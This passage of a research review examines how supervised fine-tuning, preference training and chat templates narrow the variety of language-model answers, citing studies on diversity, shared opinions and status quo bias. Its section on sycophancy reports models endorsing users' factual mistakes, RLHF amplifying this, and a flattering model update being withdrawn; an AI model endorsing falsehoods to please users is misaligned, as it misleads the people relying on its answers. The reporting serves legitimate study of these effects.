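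Another possibility is that reasoning before answering narrows the answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave Think an empty reasoning section, so that it answered at once. They concluded that this restored no variety and that the loss was therefore in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their scores for most tasks support this conclusion, but those for summaries don't. For summaries of news articles, skipping the reasoning raised diversity from 0.091 to 0.220, not far below the base model's 0.279. The judged quality of these summaries fell by 48%, so much of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries.

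### Two other model families

Other families of models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues used direct requests to have the 70-billion-parameter checkpoints of Tulu 3, a set of open models built on Llama 3.1, continue poems. Semantic diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT removed 24.6 percentage points and DPO removed 10, but the proportional losses were about equal, at 54% of the base model's diversity for SFT and 48% of the remainder for DPO. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether people or an AI model judged Tulu 3's preference pairs, so we can't attribute DPO's reduction to human taste from these figures.

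Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, studied OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They measured variety differently, by how well a separate base model could predict one answer when given the others. If the answers are varied, nine of them help little in predicting the tenth. A correction lowers the score of incoherent text, which would otherwise count as varied because it is hard to predict.

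On 150 everyday prompts, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after verifiable rewards. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total fall. On 39 prompts chosen to have many good answers, its share was about 63%. A measure that doesn't use embeddings gives the same order of stages.

### An experiment with human raters

None of this rules out human preferences as a cause of the lost variety, and an older experiment provides direct evidence that they contribute. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model, to summarise Reddit posts. They first used SFT on example summaries, then RLHF with a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons by human annotators. The penalty strength β was 0.05.

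The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. Summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Because the RLHF model started as a copy of the SFT model, the additional loss of variety must have come from the reward model, the reinforcement learning, or both.

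Another comparison suggests that reinforcement learning itself made summaries of different posts more alike, because the reward model's preferences alone can't explain the change. Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, with no further training. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied.

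They also tried a stronger KL penalty, which made summaries of the same post even less varied and lowered their quality. By the formula for the optimum, a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the SFT model and preserve more of its variety, so real training evidently doesn't always reach that optimum.

The result did not carry over to a second task, instruction following. In initial tests on existing models, which had also learned from human preferences, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, worked poorly because the answers in this task were long and RLHF made them longer. The SFT model may also have already had little variety in its answers, because its training examples all came from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model's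 diversity on either task, so their experiment shows the effect of RLHF after SFT but not how much diversity SFT had already removed.

### Why imitation narrows a model

SFT trains a model to give the example answers a high probability. If the examples cover fewer topics or approaches than the base model would, a model that fits them well will also cover fewer.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trained models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The closer a model came to matching its examples, the less varied its output was, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further. They also compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from released base models and assistants in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Variety increased with model size among the base models but decreased with size among the assistants. This may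 be because larger models can fit their examples more closely, but the released assistants may also have had preference training.

Springer and colleagues then changed the training so that imitation could not affect what the model chose to write about. During pretraining, they put a short description of each document's topic, setting and other content before its text, so the model learned to write the description first and then the text. During SFT, they trained the model on the answers but not on the descriptions. The resulting assistant still chose from the wide range of subjects in its pretraining data, but wrote in the style of an assistant. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary assistant and the base model at 2.5 billion parameters. Ordinary SFT seems to narrow stories mainly by limiting the choice of subject.

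The number of sources for the examples also matters. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, trained on the same number of SFT examples written by either one AI model or twelve. After later reinforcement learning, the version trained on examples from twelve models could solve more puzzles when it had many attempts at each. Selecting examples that took different routes to the answer helped even when one model wrote them all. This comparison is better controlled than the one between Think and Instruct, but it measures how many puzzles a model can solve, not how varied its stories or opinions are.

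Too much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can narrow a model even if the examples stay the same. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared the entropy of three checkpoints of a model learning mathematics. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it is almost certain of one.

| Amount of SFT | Entropy | Correct on one attempt | Extra problems solved with several attempts |
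|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

Going from moderate to heavy training barely improved the model's first attempt but made further attempts less useful. Between light and moderate training, entropy fell while the benefit of making several attempts rose. A model can therefore become more certain of each token without losing useful variety in its answers. An earlier study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also distinguished variety in tokens from variety in answers and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

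### The format of a conversation

Chatbot software usually wraps a user's message in a chat template, which is fixed formatting with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The same formatting recurs throughout post-training, so it can become a cue for the answers the model learned then.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared how five small assistants answered the same instructions with and without the template. Across nine tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short everyday stories, for example, semantic diversity was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, which requested a random news item 1,024 times, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template but also covered sports, health, politics and other subjects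 without it.

Even a little formatting reduces variety. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout increased variety only modestly. Removing the markers but keeping the words "user" and "assistant" increased it more, though answers were still much less varied than with the bare instruction.

One of the five assistants was an SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3, taken before any preference training. Its diversity on the same story task was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it, so the effect does not depend on preference training. The model's weights are the same in both conditions, so some of the variety remains after post-training and the template suppresses it. It is less clear how much of that variety is useful, because an assistant may drift off topic without the template, and embedding distance counts that as variety.

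Templates also complicate comparisons between stages. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model bare prompts but put the later checkpoints' prompts in a chat template. Some of the fall in variety they measured at SFT may therefore come from the template rather than the training.

### Imitation can also bring a model closer to human variety

If a model takes on the variety of its examples, varied examples should make a repetitive model less repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four small assistants on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. For each question, they told the model which demographic group to represent, then divided its collision probability by that of real respondents from the group. A ratio of 1 is again the human level, and a higher ratio means more repetition.

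Before fine-tuning, three of the four models were too repetitive, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it worse, raising its ratio on one US survey to 2.22. Chance can explain part of such a rise, since a small sample contains too many of some answers and too few of others, and a model that copies the sample will reproduce those errors. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

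Models can also start out too varied. On programming problems, the typical ratios of the same four assistants ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too repetitive. Fine-tuning on programs written by people moved all four closer to 1, reducing the variety of the Qwen models and increasing that of the Gemma models.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. If p is the distribution of human answers, q is the model's distribution, and C is the collision probability, then

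|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The KL divergence here is averaged over human answers, whereas the RLHF penalty is averaged over the model's own answers. If this divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. SFT reduces this divergence, so with enough human data and a good fit, the model's variety must approach the human level. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and a poorly fitted model can have more or less variety than humans.

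The survey results concern choosing from a short list of options, which is much simpler than writing a story. The ratio also measures only how often answers match, so a model could reach 1 while favouring different options from people. Still, the experiments help to explain why more SFT had different effects in two studies. The models of Springer and colleagues became less varied with more examples from a post-training dataset that covered a narrower range of subjects than the pretraining data. The models of Skobelev and colleagues became closer to people with more examples from thousands of people who disagreed with each other.

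## How alike are the answers of current models?

Comparing checkpoints shows how far training has moved a model from its base version, but not how much repetition people meet in finished assistants or whether they would get more variety from another company's product. Researchers who have measured these agree that the answers are alike but disagree about how alike, mostly because they compare the answers with different things.

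### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known measurements come from Jiang and colleagues, who wanted questions that people really ask. They started with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept harmless English queries of 15 to 200 characters sent to GPT-4 models. They then sorted the 37,426 remaining queries with GPT-4o's help to create Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 queries that each have many acceptable answers.

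They tested models on 100 of these queries, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to one query was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair.

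For each query, another test pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, those 50 came from about eight models; they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 such answers. Raters often disagreed, as one would expect if the queries are open. Reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating less well among answers that people considered about equally good. This matters because preference training magnifies small differences in reward. However, some of the drop in agreement would occur with any scoring method, since correlations shrink when the items being compared are nearly equal.

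These results can't show that preference training made the answers alike, because the study covers only assistants. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and plan to add base models.

### Similar compared with what?

Schaeffer and colleagues accept most of these numbers but dispute what they mean. The original study's only baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. One such pair is a blurb for an invented religion and a short text about what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Two answers that merely share a topic would score higher than 0.11.

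A stricter comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs in answers from 43 models, which Jiang's team had shared with them. To separate the ideas, they used a clustering algorithm to group the embeddings for 50 prompts and had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer to 15 prompts. The median similarity between different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with Claude's labels. A score of 0.8 is therefore only slightly above the typical score for two different ideas.

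| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to the clustering algorithm | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |

For the top row, Jiang's team used a sampling method intended to increase variety, and the figures were at least as high with ordinary sampling. Pairs of answers from one model score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The stricter comparison still shows some convergence, but much of the original score reflects only a shared topic, language and style.

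The stricter comparison may be too strict. It uses only answers from models, so if models share a writing style, even answers with different ideas will look more similar. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that human answers to the same prompts are needed to tell how much this matters.

They also question how to interpret the test in which the 50 most similar answers came from eight models. If the 25 models were impossible to tell apart, 50 answers drawn from the pool would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so models seem to keep some individual habits. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 truly different writers.

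### How many metaphors for time?

The most famous example in the original paper is a request for a metaphor involving time. The paper's first version described the 1,250 answers as forming just two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 other models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. In all, the models used 37 different comparisons, with the river dominant and the rest rarer.

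A user may not see much of that tail. It comes largely from five models that often listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that chose a single metaphor, 85% chose the river, so two picked at random would both be about rivers about 72% of the time. The critique corrects the description of the example, but the corrected version still shows less variety than two equal clusters would.

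The old answers fit the same description. Among those from the 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and anything to do with weaving in 3.3%. The original figure covered a different set of 25 models, so the weaver could have been more common in their answers.

Models' metaphors for time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other subjects in advance to compare with time, including love, food and the internet, and found that individual models' answers varied least for time. The river example therefore overstates how alike models' metaphors usually are.

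Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now call the weaver cluster secondary, and they softened the wording about the missing baseline and about the need to fix the problem in training. They had argued for a fix in training because one sampling method failed, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt did raise measured variety. The revision keeps the main similarity figures. Its limitations section also still refers to a river and weaver "dichotomy", which the labels don't support for either set of answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined.

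### How varied are people?

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also use the comparison often. Neither side of the dispute has the data to check this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but discarded the results because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

Some other studies do have human answers. For *NoveltyBench*, eight of the researchers answered 100 prompts themselves. Zhang and colleagues expected this to understate human variety, since all eight worked or studied at the same institution. The group still gave more distinct answers than most of the leading models of the time, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Those models' scores are now out of date, but the examples show the difference in variety.

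| Prompt | Five answers from GPT-4o | Eight people |
|---|---|---|
| Best car to get in 2023 | Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, five times | Eight different cars |
| A winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize | Maryam Mirzakhani four times, Terence Tao once | Seven different names |
| Roll of an imaginary 20-sided die | 13, 14, 15, 17, 17 | 7, 9, 13, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20 |

Across all 1,100 prompts in the benchmark, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers in ten attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 1.85 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76.

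Comparing one model with eight people is unfair if the aim is to describe a single mind. A person who recommends the Honda Civic today will probably recommend it again tomorrow, and nobody would call that a defect. The comparison is a better guide to what happens when many people consult one assistant instead of asking one another. Comparing different models with different people avoids the problem.

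*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* includes both comparisons. Its human answers come from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote replies to chatbot prompts. The researchers used 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human replies each, and drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open models. They used the same embedding model as the Hivemind study and its critique, so the scores can be compared.

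| Two texts | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same prompt | 0.66 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |
| Models' answers with different ideas, same prompt | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two different models, same prompt | 0.75 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |
| One model twice, same prompt | 0.86 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |

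The two studies used different prompts, and one reports medians while the other reports averages, so small differences between their rows are not very informative. In the multilingual study, answers from two different models were more alike than answers from two people, and answers from the same model were more alike still. On all 390 prompts, switching models gave more variety than asking the same model again. Switching made up a little over half of the difference in variety between one model and a group of people.

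Length could distort this, because the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. The researchers cut every text to its first 500 characters and measured similarity again, once with another embedding model and once by counting shared sequences of four characters. The difference between one model and several people hardly changed. They did not run this check when comparing different models. Cutting the texts also meant comparing the openings of long model answers with mostly complete human answers, and the opening of a chatbot's reply may be its most formulaic part.

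Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's answers were. The eight exceptions all included one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. The study included no commercial models.

### One-word answers from 105 models

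Embeddings are the weak point in much of this evidence, but very short answers can be compared without them. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 95 prompts that each asked for a one-word example of a category, and one prompt that asked for any word at all. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and include many other commercial and open models. Most answered each prompt eight times. Parikh merged plurals and variant spellings, then counted two answers as a match only if they were the same word.

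Oak made up 95% of the answers when models were asked for a tree, hammer 95% for a tool and rose 92% for a flower. For 28 of the 96 prompts, the most common answer made up at least 80% of all answers, and its median share across prompts was 58%. Answers varied most for virtues, where the most common was honesty at 23%. When the models could choose any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

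The one-word rule doesn't seem to create these favourites. Without it, oak still led with 95%, and rose fell only from 92% to 85%. Names of people were less stable. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but longer replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh.

The leading answer was also the one of the models' answers that occurs most often in written text for only 14 of the 96 prompts. Carrots made up 92% of the vegetables named and potatoes about 0.5%, although "potato" is more common in written text than "carrot". If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to how often the words occur in text, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of responses instead of 63%.

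People also favour certain answers when they name members of a category. Psychologists have long recorded these answers, and Parikh could compare them with the models' answers for 20 categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. The models also tended to leave out the answers that people give second, such as orange and tomato. This comparison is fairer than one between a single model and eight writers, because it compares many models with many people. However, it covers only very simple choices, and most requests for a story or advice allow a much wider range of answers.

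The pattern resembles the sharpening that typicality bias would produce, but imitation could also produce it. Parikh found that, in three families of open models with saved checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning moved models toward the shared answers more than any other single stage, and later stages changed little.

Models differ a good deal in how often they give the shared answers. Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how surprising its answers are compared with the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, meaning its answers had a typical probability of 50% among the other models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24 (about 42%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98 (about 25%). The highest scores belonged mostly to lightly trained models and to models that hobbyists had tuned to play characters.

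A model can score high while repeating itself if its answers differ from those of other models. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76, well above Claude Sonnet 5 at 1.19, partly because it named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts.

### Chatbots compared with a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared 27 chatbot models with Google search, a natural alternative for factual subjects. They covered 155 subjects, such as nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall, and asked about each in 200 wordings that real users had written. A model then split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

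Their measure, borrowed from ecology, is an effective number of claims, based on how unpredictable the mixture of claims is rather than on matching pairs. As in a count of species, sample size affects the result, because a brief survey misses more rare species in a rich forest than in a poor one. The researchers therefore reduced the samples so that each covered about the same proportion of what the model would say.

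Google's top 40 pages for each subject scored 3,110 for variety on average, and the most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. Search was at least 18.7% more varied than the models. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but its score is about 16% lower.

Letting the models read search results before they answered made their claims considerably more varied, especially on subjects where the search results were varied. Some of the narrowness of factual answers therefore comes from the information available to a model, and can be reduced without changing preference training.

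The scores in this comparison describe what a large group of users would see between them, since few people read 40 pages about a subject and even fewer ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways. False or irrelevant claims also raise the scores if they differ from the rest. Because the wording changed each time, the study didn't measure how much a model repeats itself when many people type the same question.

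### Are larger models less varied?

Small models usually give more varied answers than large ones, although there are exceptions and some of the extra variety is worthless. *NoveltyBench* provides the clearest figures for two families of open models whose sizes are public. Besides counting distinct answers, Zhang and colleagues calculated a usefulness score out of 10. A reward model rates the quality of each answer, repeats count for nothing, and later answers count for less because a user may stop asking.

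| Family | Parameters, in billions | Distinct answers in ten | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3 | 405 | 3.20 | 3.39 |

In the Gemma family, the smallest model was the most varied and also the most useful over repeated requests. The smallest Llama model was even more varied but had the lowest usefulness score in its family, so many of its different answers must have been poor. Variety doesn't always fall as models get larger. The largest Llama model gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o gave slightly more than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

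Wright and colleagues also found that larger models generally make less varied factual claims. Without access to search results, medium-sized models had an effective number of about 910 claims, while small models had about 220 more and large models about 190 fewer. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same facts however someone phrases the question.

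Ability may matter more than size. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* found that models that translated better into a language also gave answers in that language that were more alike, relative to people's answers. This remained true after the researchers excluded cases in which a model often replied in the wrong language. The finding is a correlation, however, and more capable models may also have had more post-training. Springer and colleagues found that stories became less varied with model size only among assistants, which also suggests that post-training plays a role, not size alone.

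The pattern is harder to check in the newest commercial models because developers rarely disclose their sizes. In the one-word test, the most common answer's share averaged 64% among models from the major laboratories and 56% among small open models and others tuned for characters or search. These groups differ in training as well as size. Excluding the 17 major-laboratory models marketed as small or fast raised the average only from 64% to 65%, so small commercial models seem to give much the same answers as larger ones.

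### Are newer models more alike?

Whether answers are becoming more or less varied depends on what researchers measure. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of factual claims had increased since late 2022 in every model family they tested except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. All the models they tested were released by the end of 2025. Part of the gain may come from newer models giving more detailed replies, which would contain more distinct claims even if the main points stayed the same.

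Metaphors show no such improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 among answers from the same model. That is close to the level in the original Hivemind study, although the prompts and models differ. It also broadly fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that individual models have mostly become more repetitive, though less like one another.

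One-word answers, by contrast, mostly became more alike between models. In Parikh's scores, later models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Qwen tended to give the shared answers more often. Gemini's score fell from 2.11 bits for 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash, and OpenAI's fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. This may partly reflect when each company released flagship models and cheaper versions, since the trend across all providers disappears once the analysis accounts for that difference.

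The scores of Claude models also fell at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5. In the fifth generation, Sonnet 5 scored 1.19 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, nearly as high as Claude 3 Haiku.

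## Are the answers that remain safe, average or simply better?

The claim that the answers left after training are simply better is partly right, but how far it holds depends heavily on the task. The usual explanation is that these answers are safe and average, but "average" describes them poorly.

### The most common view may belong to one camp

Suppose 100 people rate a proposed law from 1 (terrible) to 7 (excellent). Forty-six choose 6, forty-four choose 2 and ten choose 4. The mean is 4.04 and the median is 4, but the most common rating is 6. If a model always argues for a 6, its answers match the most common rating rather than the average, and 54 of the 100 people chose a different rating. The 44 who chose 2 would probably not call those answers safe.

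As with the four stories ranked by 100 raters, preference training on the same people's choices could produce a partisan model or a moderate one, depending on which answers they compare. If each person prefers the answer closest to their own rating, and the data include only answers that argue for a 6 or a 2, the ten people in the middle split evenly and 6 wins by 51 to 49. Training can then magnify that slight majority. If the data also include a balanced answer at 4, it beats 6 by 54 to 46 and 2 by 56 to 44.

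Dierking and colleagues deliberately made models partisan. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. When supervised fine-tuning favoured one end, the models chose that end on nearly all new questions well before they had seen all the training data once, even if they had originally leaned the other way. The preference carried over to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words. DPO and RLHF also shifted the models' default towards the favoured end. The experiment shows what a one-sided signal does, but not how one-sided the training of commercial chatbots is.

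### Whose opinions do models express?

According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), early research on this question, such as *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), mainly compared models with demographic groups in the United States. Later studies have looked at other countries and at particular subjects, especially the environment.

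Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, tested 31 models and found that they often expressed progressive environmental views, with no systematic link to a model's size or origin. Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, compared several models with a 2024 United Nations climate survey and found no significant bias toward specific demographic groups. Both could be right, since a model can be greener than the public without resembling any one group within it. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that six models understated disagreement when they played survey respondents.

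Two answers can share most of their content and still reach opposite conclusions, so a fall in semantic diversity doesn't prove that a model has settled on one opinion. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this with a classifier that judges whether one text contradicts or implies another. On questions about contested values, Olmo 3 Think had lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, yet its answers contradicted one another more than they agreed. Instruct's answers agreed more than they contradicted, which suggests that its positions had narrowed as well as its content. The researchers could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from a real range of views or from incoherence.

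### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. It fits poorly with the idea that training leads to one average answer, because a sycophantic model gives opposite answers to users with opposite beliefs. Replies may therefore vary more between users even as they become more predictable for each user.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the formula for the optimum to work out when training makes this worse. In the simplest case, every answer that endorses the user's mistake scores 0.2 points more than every answer that corrects it. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 7.4. A model that endorsed the mistake 20% of the time before training would do so 65% of the time afterwards. A model that started at 1% would reach about 7%, so training does less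 harm to a model that already corrects the mistake almost every time.

Real endorsements and corrections vary in reward, so the exact condition compares the average of exp(r/β) among endorsements with the same average among corrections. If β is large, this is nearly the same as comparing average rewards. If β is small, the highest rewards dominate, and a few endorsements with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even though corrections have a higher average reward.

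The rewards come from raters, but the reward model won't necessarily favour agreement just because most raters prefer it in most comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the result depends on the average log-odds of preferring the endorsement across all comparisons between an endorsement and a correction. For example, if 55% of raters prefer the endorsement in nine comparisons and 95% prefer the correction in a tenth, the average is about −0.11. The reward model then favours corrections overall, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine mild ones.

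Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the others.

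Preference scores thus favoured the truth on most of these questions. But a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than its SFT version did. Apparently, the minority of prompts on which rewards favour agreement can have a disproportionate effect.

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. They also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse if the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers.

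In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The problem has continued. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London, which found that users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established scientific facts. Kunkel and colleagues found that the models they tested also shifted their environmental views to match a user's stated ideology.

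### House style

"Average" doesn't describe chatbots' writing style well either. Very long answers, carrots as the default vegetable and characters named Elias are typical of chatbots but not of human writing.

Preference training can also make wording more varied while making content more alike. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared open models after different kinds of post-training. In creative writing, preference-tuned models used more varied wording than SFT models, but an AI judge found their themes and concepts more alike. In programming, their wording and code structure became less varied. The creative-writing result suggests that preference training doesn't simply favour familiar phrasing, since that would probably have made the wording of stories less varied too.

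The source of a house style is harder to identify. Human raters may prefer it, but a model can also pick it up through supervised fine-tuning on examples written by another model.

### Caution and the status quo

"Safe" might mean that an answer avoids harm, avoids commitment, or recommends leaving things as they are. The third is the easiest to measure, because researchers can change which option is already in place and keep the rest of the decision the same.

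Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović did this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper in *Environmental Research Communications*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts. In the first, a political staffer asks whether wind farms should stop their turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it. The same chatbot advises keeping the pause.

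The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 responses. On average, the chatbots supported existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%.

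Support was about twice as common, though the study also gives an odds ratio of 7.5, which compares odds rather than percentages. The two overall percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from an analysis that adjusts for differences between scenarios or chatbots. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so the bias seems to be widely shared. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

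The chatbots showed no strong sign of this lean in advice on recipes or home heating. For cars, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that they were more likely to recommend an electric vehicle to users who said they lived in Norway than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, they recommended electric vehicles less often than people were already buying them, so the advice lagged behind what had become typical.

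A preference for existing policy isn't always a mistake. Repealing a policy causes problems of its own, and the policy's existence is weak evidence that somebody found it workable. But the experiment shows that the chatbots did not hold one fixed opinion on each trade-off. It doesn't show that human feedback caused their preference for existing policy, because the researchers tested finished chatbots. People have a well-known status quo bias too, and models could have learned it from human writing.

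The wording of the question may account for some of the effect. In the turbine example, both pieces of advice amount to saying "no" to what the staffer asked. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate study in which models, unlike people, were biased toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A bias toward "no" can look like caution, but if a user asks, "Should I hold back?", answering "no" means recommending the riskier course.

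Developers also deliberately teach models to refuse dangerous requests and add warnings. This caution can make answers more alike, but it is a different process from concentration on typical answers. A cautious model could still vary the wording of its warnings or suggest many different safe activities, while a reckless one could give the same dangerous advice every time. Much of the repetition in earlier experiments has no plausible connection with safety, such as repeatedly giving oak as an example of a tree or using a metaphor about a river.

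Dierking and colleagues separated refusal from narrowing more directly. After one-sided training, their models often failed to give the opposing answer even when told to take that side. Few of these failures were refusals. In most cases the model also failed to recognise which of the two answers matched the requested side.

### How much of the lost variety was error?

An arithmetic problem can have many different wrong answers, so a model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers. To find out how much of the lost diversity came from this, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity for all 16 answers to a prompt and again for only the correct ones, then compared how far each figure fell during post-training.

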